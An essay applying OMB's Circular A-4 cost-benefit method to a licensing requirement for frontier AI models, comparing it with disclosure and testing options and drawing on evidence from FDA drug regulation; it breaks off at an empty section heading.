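# Licensing frontier AI as the strictest option in a Circular A-4 regulatory analysis

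## What Circular A-4 requires and what a licence is

Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to US federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of their rules. Before issuing a major rule, an agency must estimate the rule's costs and benefits and compare them with those of stricter and weaker ways of addressing the same problem. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The strictest option for regulating them, short of a moratorium, is to require a licence, which means a developer may not train or release a model until an agency approves it. Weaker options include requiring developers to publish safety information or run tests.

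No agency appears to have published a Circular A-4 analysis of such a licence. An analyst would have to combine OMB's method with the record of older licensing regimes for drugs, reactors and aircraft, and with rough estimates of harm and delay.

### Who has to write the analysis

The duty comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which is still in force. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' draft rules, administers the order. An agency sends OIRA a list of its planned actions, and OIRA normally decides within ten business days which are "significant". An action is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or may materially harm a sector, jobs, health or safety. It is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's work, changes the budgetary effect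 of fees or entitlements, or raises novel legal or policy issues.

Rules that reach $100 million, which OIRA calls economically significant, need the full analysis. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, by OIRA's acting head Jeffrey Clark (2025), requires agencies to add a formal quantitative treatment of uncertainty for rules above $1 billion. President Biden raised the lower threshold to $200 million in 2023, the figure used in the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). Clark's guidance and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) both use $100 million again. The difference hardly matters for a frontier licence, because the effect of holding back one commercially important model for a few weeks would very probably exceed either threshold.

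OIRA then has up to 90 days to review the draft, and the agency may not publish it before the review ends. OIRA can send a rule back if the analysis is poor or does not justify the standard the agency chose. However, a weak result does not automatically block a rule. Agencies should pick the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. An administration's priorities also count, and the Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one of several inputs.

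If Congress ordered an agency to license frontier models, the agency would generally still have to produce a regulatory analysis, which would have to count the effects of the statute itself as well as those of the agency's own choices. Perhaps more likely, Congress would pass a testing or disclosure law, and the agency would study a licence only as the strict alternative. OMB allows analysts to assess options that the statute does not permit when doing so gives the public useful information.

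The agency would write this analysis once, for the rule that creates the licence, rather than for each model, because the order covers rules of general effect and an approval or refusal decides a single case. The analyst therefore has to predict, before the first application arrives, how often the agency will refuse, how long its decisions will take and how often they will be wrong.

Until 2025 Congress could have exempted an AI regulator from OIRA review by making it an independent commission like the Federal Communications Commission. Presidents had left such bodies outside Executive Order 12866 because Congress designed them to be independent of the White House. President Trump ended the practice in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Independent regulators must now submit their significant rules to OIRA, and the only exception is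 the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy. Clark's list of newly covered bodies ends with any "similar agency designated by statute", which would include a new AI commission.

Independent agencies now submit items to OIRA for review. OIRA's public log of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, includes one on prediction markets that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission submitted in November 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer precedent because its main business is licensing. It is also an independent agency and must now submit its rules and guidance to OIRA, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

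An AI commission would probably not escape the analysis, then, but a later president could revoke the order. The courts have also been reconsidering how independent such agencies may be. In January the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) described their viability as uncertain, though a ruling for presidential control would strengthen OIRA's authority over them. Executive Order 12866 also exempts some rules, including those on a military or foreign affairs function. If Congress placed the licence under a defence agency, lawyers could argue over whether that exemption applied.

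### The version in force

OMB issued the Circular in September 2003 and left it in place for twenty years before proposing a revision (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*). The Biden administration finished that revision in November 2023. The revision lowered the main discount rate to 2 percent and gave agencies more guidance on distributional effects and on effects that are hard to price.

The 2023 text lasted fifteen months. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which also demands ten repeals for each new rule, directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the previous version. OMB did so by memorandum on 12 February 2025, and its list of memoranda showed no later one on the Circular as of late June 2026. Guides to regulatory analysis written while the 2023 text was in force therefore describe a method that agencies no longer use.

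The discount rate is one of two features of the 2003 text that bear directly on a frontier licence. It is the annual percentage by which an analyst shrinks future costs and benefits to express them in today's money. Agencies must report results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate approximates how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and the 7 percent rate approximates the pre-tax return on private capital. The 7 percent rate dates from the 1992 Circular A-94. OMB's director restored that circular separately and revoked its 2023 replacement in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025).

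Preventing an AI disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage thirty years from now is worth about $552 billion today at the abandoned 2 percent rate, $412 billion at 3 percent and only $131 billion at 7 percent. The costs of a licence start at once. Discounting therefore weakens the case for a licence mainly among people who think the danger is distant. If the disaster is five years off, preventing it is worth $863 billion at 3 percent and $713 billion at 7 percent, and the choice of rate is unlikely to change the conclusion.

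The other feature is the analysis's focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, with effects abroad reported separately. The United States has roughly 4 percent of the world's people, so if a model helped someone start a pandemic that struck all countries equally, the main tally would include about 4 percent of the deaths. It would also leave out some of a licence's costs, such as the losses to foreign customers when a model is delayed. On balance this focus probably counts against a licence, because much of the profit from American frontier models goes to American owners, while the worst harms would spread worldwide.

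### Need, alternatives, costs and benefits

The Office of Management and Budget (2003) says that a good analysis explains why the rule is needed, examines alternatives, and evaluates the costs and benefits of the proposal and its main alternatives.

The need for a regulation is usually a market failure. The standard kinds are an externality (a harm that falls on people outside the transaction), market power, and asymmetric information, where one side knows much more than the other. Frontier AI plausibly involves externality and asymmetric information, because a developer does not bear the full cost of a disaster its model causes and knows more about the model than buyers or the public do. Clark wanted agencies to also measure how large the failure is, and not to assume that a single policy corrects it. This is hard to do for a licence, which is meant to prevent harms that have not yet happened.

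The alternatives must be potentially effective and reasonably feasible, so an analyst could drop a licence from the comparison by showing that no agency could run it. A licence must also overcome the Circular's presumption against controls on entry to a market.

Analysts measure costs and benefits against a baseline, the best estimate of what would happen without the rule. They should include side effects and describe in words any effects they cannot put into dollars. Costs are opportunity costs, meaning everything people give up because of the rule, so they include the value lost when a model arrives three months late as well as the developer's legal fees.

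### How the Circular treats stringency

OMB expects both costs and benefits to rise as a rule gets stricter, with each extra step usually costing more than the last and often adding less benefit. It asks agencies to analyse at least three options: the one they prefer, a stricter one and a weaker one. For each option, the analyst reports the total costs and benefits and their differences from those of the next weaker option. The difference in benefits minus the difference in costs is the incremental net benefit.

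The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year, and show why the steps matter.

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar | Incremental net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30 | 5 | 25 | 6.0 | 25 |
| Preferred | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 | 35 |
| Stricter | 130 | 90 | 40 | 1.4 | −20 |

Compared with no rule, the stricter option looks worthwhile because its benefits exceed its costs by $40 million. But it adds $50 million in costs and only $30 million in benefits relative to the preferred option. Ranking the options by their ratio of benefits to costs misleads in the opposite direction. It favours the weaker option, which returns six dollars for each dollar spent but yields $35 million less in net benefit than the preferred option. OMB tells agencies to go by the size of the net benefit, not the ratio.

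This means that the danger of frontier models, however great, does not by itself justify a licence. A supporter has to show that a licence would prevent enough harm beyond what testing or disclosure would already prevent. For the same reason, an opponent cannot refute the case for a licence just by showing that disclosure is cost-effective.

The method assumes that stricter options both cost more and protect more. A licence might cost more than mandatory testing and protect less, for instance if it drove development to places the agency could not monitor. An analyst should check that the extra benefit exists before pricing it.

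### What makes a rule a licence

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how US federal agencies make decisions, defines licences broadly to include permits, certificates and registrations. For comparing options, it is more useful to define a licence narrowly, as a rule that makes an activity unlawful until an agency approves it. A training licence applies before a large training run starts, and a deployment licence applies before a developer releases a finished model or puts it to wide use.

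What separates a licence from its neighbours is who must act first, and who has to prove what.

| Instrument | What the developer does before release | If the agency does nothing | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tells the agency that it has a model | Release goes ahead | The agency must show a failure to register |
| Disclosure | Publishes or files safety information | Release goes ahead | The agency must show that information is missing or false |
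| Mandatory testing | Runs set tests and reports the results | Release goes ahead | The agency must show a failure to test |
| Blocking power | Nothing, or gives notice and waits | Release goes ahead | The agency must usually prove that the model is dangerous |
| Licence | Applies, with evidence | Release stays unlawful | The developer must satisfy the agency that the model is safe enough |

Real laws don't always fit neatly into these categories. A testing rule becomes a licence if an agency must certify that a model has passed before it can be released. Merger control resembles a licence but is a blocking power with a waiting period. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but they may then go ahead if the government does nothing. To stop them for good, the government must normally win in court or before an administrative judge.

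The middle column of the table matters because an agency with too few experts will miss deadlines under any of these rules. Under a blocking power, models reach the market when the agency is late, whereas under a licence its delays keep models off the market, including harmless ones.

### The regulator's two errors

Any agency that decides which models may go ahead can be wrong in two ways.

| | Agency approves | Agency refuses or delays |
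|---|---|---|
| The model would do serious harm | Wrongful approval: the public suffers the harm | Correct refusal: the public avoids the harm |
| The model is safe enough | Correct approval: the public gets the benefits | Wrongful refusal: the public loses the benefits, or waits for them |

These outcomes translate into the Circular's terms. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *d* the chance that the agency stops a dangerous one, and *H* the net harm this prevents. Let *f* be the chance that it refuses a sound model, *B* the value the public then loses, and *c* the cost of paperwork and waiting for each application. Leaving aside any improvement that developers make because they expect a review, the net benefit per application is

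*p* × *d* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* − *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 models in 100 are dangerous and that the agency stops 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. For every 100 models, it stops on average 1.6 dangerous ones and 9.8 sound ones. Even before counting *c*, the licence has a net benefit only if the harm from one dangerous model is more than about six times the value of one sound model. Calculating how large an unmeasured benefit must be to justify a rule is called break-even analysis.

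If the agency became more cautious without getting better at telling dangerous models from sound ones, it might stop 95 percent of the dangerous models and 30 percent of the sound ones. It would then catch an extra 0.3 dangerous models and block an extra 19.6 sound ones, or about 65 sound models for each dangerous one. The extra caution is worthwhile only if a dangerous model does more than 65 times as much harm as a sound one does good, which may well be true if the harm is a catastrophe. Better tests would help more than extra caution, since they can reduce both errors.

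The errors also differ in how easy they are to undo. A developer whose model is wrongly refused can gather more evidence and apply again, so the loss is often a delay of months. If the agency wrongly approves a model, it may be able to order the developer to withdraw it from the developer's own servers. But the agency cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

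## Define the licensing option, the weaker options and the baseline

### What a licence has to specify

"Licensing" covers rules with very different costs and benefits. One agency might inspect six companies once a year and let them release what they like between inspections, while another might spend six months testing every new model. An analyst cannot estimate the cost of licensing frontier AI without knowing which kind of rule is proposed.

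The agency can require a licence before training, before release, or both. Before training, it has no model to test, so it can judge only the developer's plans: how large the run will be, how well the weights will be protected, and what the developer will do if a dangerous ability appears. But a training licence can prevent harms that do not depend on release, such as the theft of a half-finished model. A deployment licence lets the agency test the model, though by then the developer has spent the money to train it and will push hard for approval.

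A licence can attach to each model, like the approval of a new drug, or to the company, like an airline's operating certificate. If six companies each released five models a year, model licences would require 30 reviews and company licences only six. Company licences are cheaper to run, but a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model. Model licences also need a rule for which updates require a new licence, because developers revise their models constantly. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published by the developer of the Claude models, contains a usable test, although it was proposed for deciding when a developer must publish new safety documents. The test is met if a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than anything the developer has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

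Deciding which developers to cover is harder. Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Regulators can check these figures easily. However, a company that spent $900 million a year on AI research and earned nothing from AI would be exempt however capable its model was, and the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. A threshold based on capability follows the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, though it admits that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

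The legal standard largely determines how often the regulator wrongly refuses safe models and how often it wrongly approves dangerous ones. If a developer must show that a model is "safe", the agency can refuse almost anything, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help an attacker. If the developer must show only that its model adds little risk beyond that of models already on the market, most applications will succeed, and the total risk can grow with each approval.

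A statute might give the agency 30 days or a year to decide, and might let it pause the deadline whenever it asks for more data. The statute must also specify whether the developer may proceed if the agency misses the deadline. If so, the rule is only a blocking power with a waiting period. Under a licence, the developer must keep waiting, and its main remedy is to ask a court to order a decision.

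The agency also needs a way to withdraw a licence when new evidence appears. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it must usually give the holder written notice and a chance to comply first. It can skip both if the holder acted wilfully or if public health or safety requires it. Withdrawing a licence does little once people have downloaded a model's weights, so the agency would have reason to demand stronger evidence before an open release.

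Many licensing proposals apply only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. A developer could then use an unlicensed model internally for months, including to build the next one. Such a licence would not address accidents during internal use, and it might encourage companies to delay releasing their most capable models.

### Proposals that amount to a licence

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, listed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Governments could license the deployment and perhaps the development of frontier models, or they could give a supervisory body the power to find and punish violations. Anderljung and colleagues did not commit to licensing, and they worried both about stifling innovation and about regulators moving too slowly for the technology.

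Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a more definite scheme in September 2023. Their short bipartisan framework would have required companies that build advanced general-purpose models to obtain a licence from an independent body. To keep it, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. This is closer to licensing the company than to approving each model. The framework set no review deadline or standard of proof, so an analyst could not have estimated its costs.

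The two senators' later bill looks weaker. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a programme of mandatory reviews at the Energy Department. That is mandatory testing rather than licensing, unless a developer must wait for a favourable result before release.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a much fuller design. It applies only to the largest AI projects. Developers need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the agency keeps monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador also lists ways the scheme could fail. Developers might deploy without permission, the tests might be unreliable, it might be impossible to define when a model is ready, and harmless models might fill the approval queue.

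*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes a deployment licence. Reviewers would examine every frontier model before release and bar any that failed. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, or a government-licensed private auditor, which the bills call an independent verification organisation. A scheme that forbids release until a reviewer clears the model is a licence, even if the reviewer is a private company, though Sexton denies that the goal is to give the government a standing veto. Decisions would have time limits and be reversible where possible, and trusted operators of critical infrastructure would get new models before the public.

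Senator Adam Schiff introduced a federal licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like Sexton's second route, it relies on private verification organisations for the testing.

### Proposals that stop short of a licence

In most other proposals, the government may stop a model, but the developer does not need permission to go ahead. The narrowest is a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a broader draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate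 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on auditors. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the Act doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards.

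The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would create a much stricter power to block models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they are used inside or outside the company. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues rate this draft as stronger than the MONITOR Act, although the MONITOR Act is the licensing option. They also note that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

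That ranking complicates the Circular's scheme of weaker and stricter options. A blocking power with strong standards and evaluators on site may prevent more harm than a licence with an easy test. To measure the licence's own effect, an analyst has to hold coverage, tests and standards as constant as possible and change only who needs whose permission.

Anthropic's June framework combines disclosure, testing and a possible power to block models. Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would review their risk assessments. Anthropic offered policymakers a range of enforcement options. An agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

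The framework limits these remedies to listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator without enough access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It also suggests checks on the agency, such as barring it from acting on its own risk assessment and requiring it to sue in court. If Congress adopted both, the government could catch few dangerous models that the developer and its evaluator had missed.

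Anthropic then drafted a bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The company told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), that the bill represented the proposals in its framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the conditions for blocking a model:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
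- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must petition a federal court and make the case itself.

The court would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

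Safety advocates reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the court would not have to weigh the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. He also argued that the bill would make court orders against models harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators, who could certify themselves, to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim nonetheless preferred parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and automated AI research.

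The draft would almost eliminate wrongful refusals, one of the regulator's two errors. It would probably do so by allowing the release of most models whose danger is serious but uncertain. The danger is usually uncertain before release, and a court can hardly find a harm imminent when nobody outside the company has used the model.

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is still a blocking power rather than a licence, because training may start unless the government objects, but the waiting period would impose some of the same delay as a licence.

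### The baseline: voluntary on paper

The baseline starts with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

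Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This disclaimer does not bind Congress or reduce the powers that agencies hold under other laws.

A developer can decline to take part in the review, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns. Because the tests concern hacking, a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon.

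Some developers had begun to share models before the order. In May CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading companies for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY.

California, New York and Illinois also require disclosure, through laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same priorities, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. An analyst who credited a federal disclosure rule with all the benefits of disclosure would therefore count many of them twice. If the federal rule also overrode the state laws, as several proposals would, its net effect on safety could be negative.

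The largest developers have made voluntary promises too. On 29 September the White House announced a second executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to put minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

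The baseline is a forecast, so it should include these promises only to the extent that companies are likely to keep them. Companies might abandon them under commercial pressure, or keep them because customers and insurers come to demand it. Bills that Congress has not passed belong among the options, not in the baseline.

### How the review has worked in practice

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5. The directive in effect suspended access to the model worldwide, without any licensing law. Anthropic's public statement on the directive also named Mythos 5. The Mythos models had already drawn concern over their hacking abilities.

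In Sexton's account of the dispute, another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government had not carried out a systematic evaluation or found Fable riskier than other models. It eventually lifted the restrictions but did not explain why or list any changes that had made the model safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, faced no such order. He asks whether Anthropic's falling-out with the Department of War played a part but does not show that it did. The episode is still good evidence that officials can stop a frontier model without a published standard, deadline or explanation.

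Officials finished the framework for voluntary review by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The White House planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Large companies have read the rules but most open-source developers have not, which Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) thinks favours the large companies. There appears to be no public record of how many models the government has reviewed or how long the reviews took.

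Several observers think the United States already licenses frontier models in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and Sexton calls a government veto over releases the status quo. They may be overstating it, since the order leaves developers free to refuse and the Fable directive is the only clear case of a veto. But a developer that has seen a rival lose its product overnight has a strong reason to wait for government approval.

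This disagreement affects the estimated effects of licensing. If a licence takes 90 days, a developer that would otherwise have released its model at once loses 90 days. A developer that would have given the government 30 days anyway loses 60, and one that officials would have kept waiting for 90 days loses none. The benefits of licensing are also smaller if an informal veto already prevents some of the harm. Under the Circular, agencies should consider more than one baseline when the choice makes a large difference, as it does here. The main baseline should be the voluntary review as the order describes it, with a second calculation for the case in which developers already wait for clearance.

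If the second baseline is right, a licence would mainly replace private conversations with a public standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. That might even speed up some releases.

### Legal limits

A licensing requirement would almost certainly need a new statute. An agency may issue rules only within the authority Congress has given it, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear congressional authorisation for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Licensing frontier AI would very likely count as one. The closest existing authority is export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. The Fable directive showed how far that power extends, but it would be a weak legal basis for a permanent licence on releases inside the United States because Congress did not write it for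 that purpose.

A statute would not settle the constitutional objection. A prior restraint is a government rule that forbids speech before it happens, and US courts presume such rules to be invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film licensing board, the Supreme Court accepted licensing of speech only if the censor carried the burden of proof, decided within a short fixed period and allowed a prompt court ruling. An AI licence that makes the developer prove its model safe conflicts directly with the rule on the burden of proof.

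Whether that rule applies depends on whether releasing a model is speech, which the courts have not settled. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated computer code as speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

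Following *Corley*, the government would argue that a licence concerned with weapons and hacking regulates what a model can do. Model weights also seem less likely to qualify for protection as speech than source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas. The government's case would probably be strongest for a training licence, since training a model communicates nothing, and weakest for a ban on publishing weights. The licence would be very hard to defend if officials could refuse a model because of the political opinions in its output.

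An analyst can still include a licence because the Circular allows agencies to assess options that current law forbids. Agencies should also identify any legal constraint that rules out the best approach and estimate its opportunity cost, partly because Congress may find the figure useful. If a licence had the largest net benefit, the opportunity cost would be the net benefit the public loses because no statute authorises the licence. Congress cannot remove a constitutional bar with an ordinary law, so it makes sense to analyse a licence that might survive in court, with a short deadline and quick judicial review.

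### Five options

The four regulatory options below have the same coverage, so that the differences between them come from the rules. They cover developers above the size thresholds in Anthropic's framework, the four dangers it lists, and each new model that is materially more capable or less well protected than the developer's earlier ones. They also cover foreign developers that release models in the United States. Each option keeps the safety duties of the one before it. The time limits are assumptions for the comparison and do not come from any bill.

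| Option | What the developer must do | What the government can do | If the government does nothing | Closest proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Baseline | Obey state disclosure laws; it may also offer a model for up to 30 days of federal review | Use existing powers, such as export controls | Release goes ahead | June 2026 order; September accord |
| B. Disclosure | Publish a safety framework, test results and a risk report every six months; report serious incidents | Penalise missing or false information | Release goes ahead | State laws; the transparency part of Anthropic's framework |
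| C. Mandatory testing with blocking power | Run set tests, admit an independent evaluator and file the results 30 days before release | Block a model by showing that it poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Release goes ahead after 30 days | FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act; Amodei's plan |
| D. Deployment licence | Apply with evidence that the model poses no significant risk of catastrophe | Approve, refuse, set conditions or revoke; it must decide within 90 days | Release stays unlawful, but the developer can ask a court to order a decision | MONITOR Act; Third Way's plan |
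| E. Training and deployment licence | Also apply before each large training run | Also approve or refuse the run within 60 days, and set terms for security and internal use | Neither training nor release may begin | *Certified Safe* |

Option C falls in the middle of a wide range of related proposals. Anthropic's October draft would be a much weaker form, because the government would have to prove an imminent danger in court before it could stop anything. The SAFE AI Act would be a stronger form, because it puts government evaluators inside the companies and covers internal use.

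Options C and D apply the same tests and the same standard of risk. They differ in the length of the wait, in who has the burden of proof, and in what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If a court put the burden of proof on the government under option D, and Congress let developers release models once the deadline passed, option D would become option C with a 90-day wait.

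## Evidence from drug approval

Economists have studied drug approval since the early 1970s, and it offers more evidence than any other licensing regime about the costs of licensing and what it prevents. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company first tests the compound on animals, which takes one to six years. With the FDA's permission, it then runs trials on people for about ten more years (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019, *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*). After the trials, it submits the results for final review, which can take from two months to more than five years.

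### How a veto became a licence

A 1938 law introduced safety reviews but gave the FDA only sixty days to reject a drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling it. Much like option C, the law combined a waiting period with a power to block.

Congress tightened the law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market under the earlier, weaker law by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data. Each request restarted the sixty-day review period.

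The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists the other changes. Companies now had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and the agency gained control over advertising claims. Congress also ended automatic approval after sixty days, so companies now needed a licence from the FDA, which previously could only block a drug.

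Because Congress made all these changes at once, studies of the 1962 changes measure their combined effect. Proving effectiveness is probably the most expensive of the requirements, and the deployment licence in option D would not require a developer to prove that its model is useful. The economist Tomas Philipson told Fox News that drugs take about a decade to get through the FDA and that most of that time is spent on effectiveness trials (Macias 2026, *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*). The evidence from 1962 may therefore well overstate how much more a licence would cost than a blocking power.

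### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) was the first cost-benefit analysis of the amendments. Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of earlier demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, projected it forward and treated the gap between the projection and the actual number as the effect of the law. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Peltzman estimated that the amendments cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

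Peltzman used experts' ratings to check whether the missing drugs would have been useless, which would have made the fall welcome. Fewer than one new drug in ten was rated ineffective, both before and after 1962. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective even took a slightly larger share of sales after the amendments. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

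The projection is the weak point because Peltzman attributed the entire gap to regulation. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted them without the regulation. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. One economist told Congress that this fear would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA's staff had done nothing.

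Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of a shortage of discoveries, fear of another thalidomide and better safety tests, which should have affected both countries. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table gives the number of new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research, in 1963 prices.

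| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |

Between the first period and the last, research productivity fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except American regulation, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. Using regressions that control for earlier trends, Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the amendments raised this cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 over the first decade. This increase is more than a third of the total rise in cost over the period.

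They designed the comparison so that any error would understate the amendments' effect. Britain tightened its own rules during the 1960s, and British companies developed many drugs for the American market, so regulation also caused some of the British decline. But the British data begin only two years before the amendments, and the two industries might have declined at different rates without them. Counting drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a cure. The FDA's commissioner argued in 1974 that the number of truly important drugs had held steady. Grabowski and colleagues replied that new drugs' share of total sales had fallen from 20 percent in 1957–61 to 5.5 percent in 1967–71.

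This is a better estimate than Peltzman's of what the amendments cost, but it leaves out their benefits. To calculate the net benefit, an analyst would need a separate estimate of the harm the amendments prevented.

### Generics and vaccines

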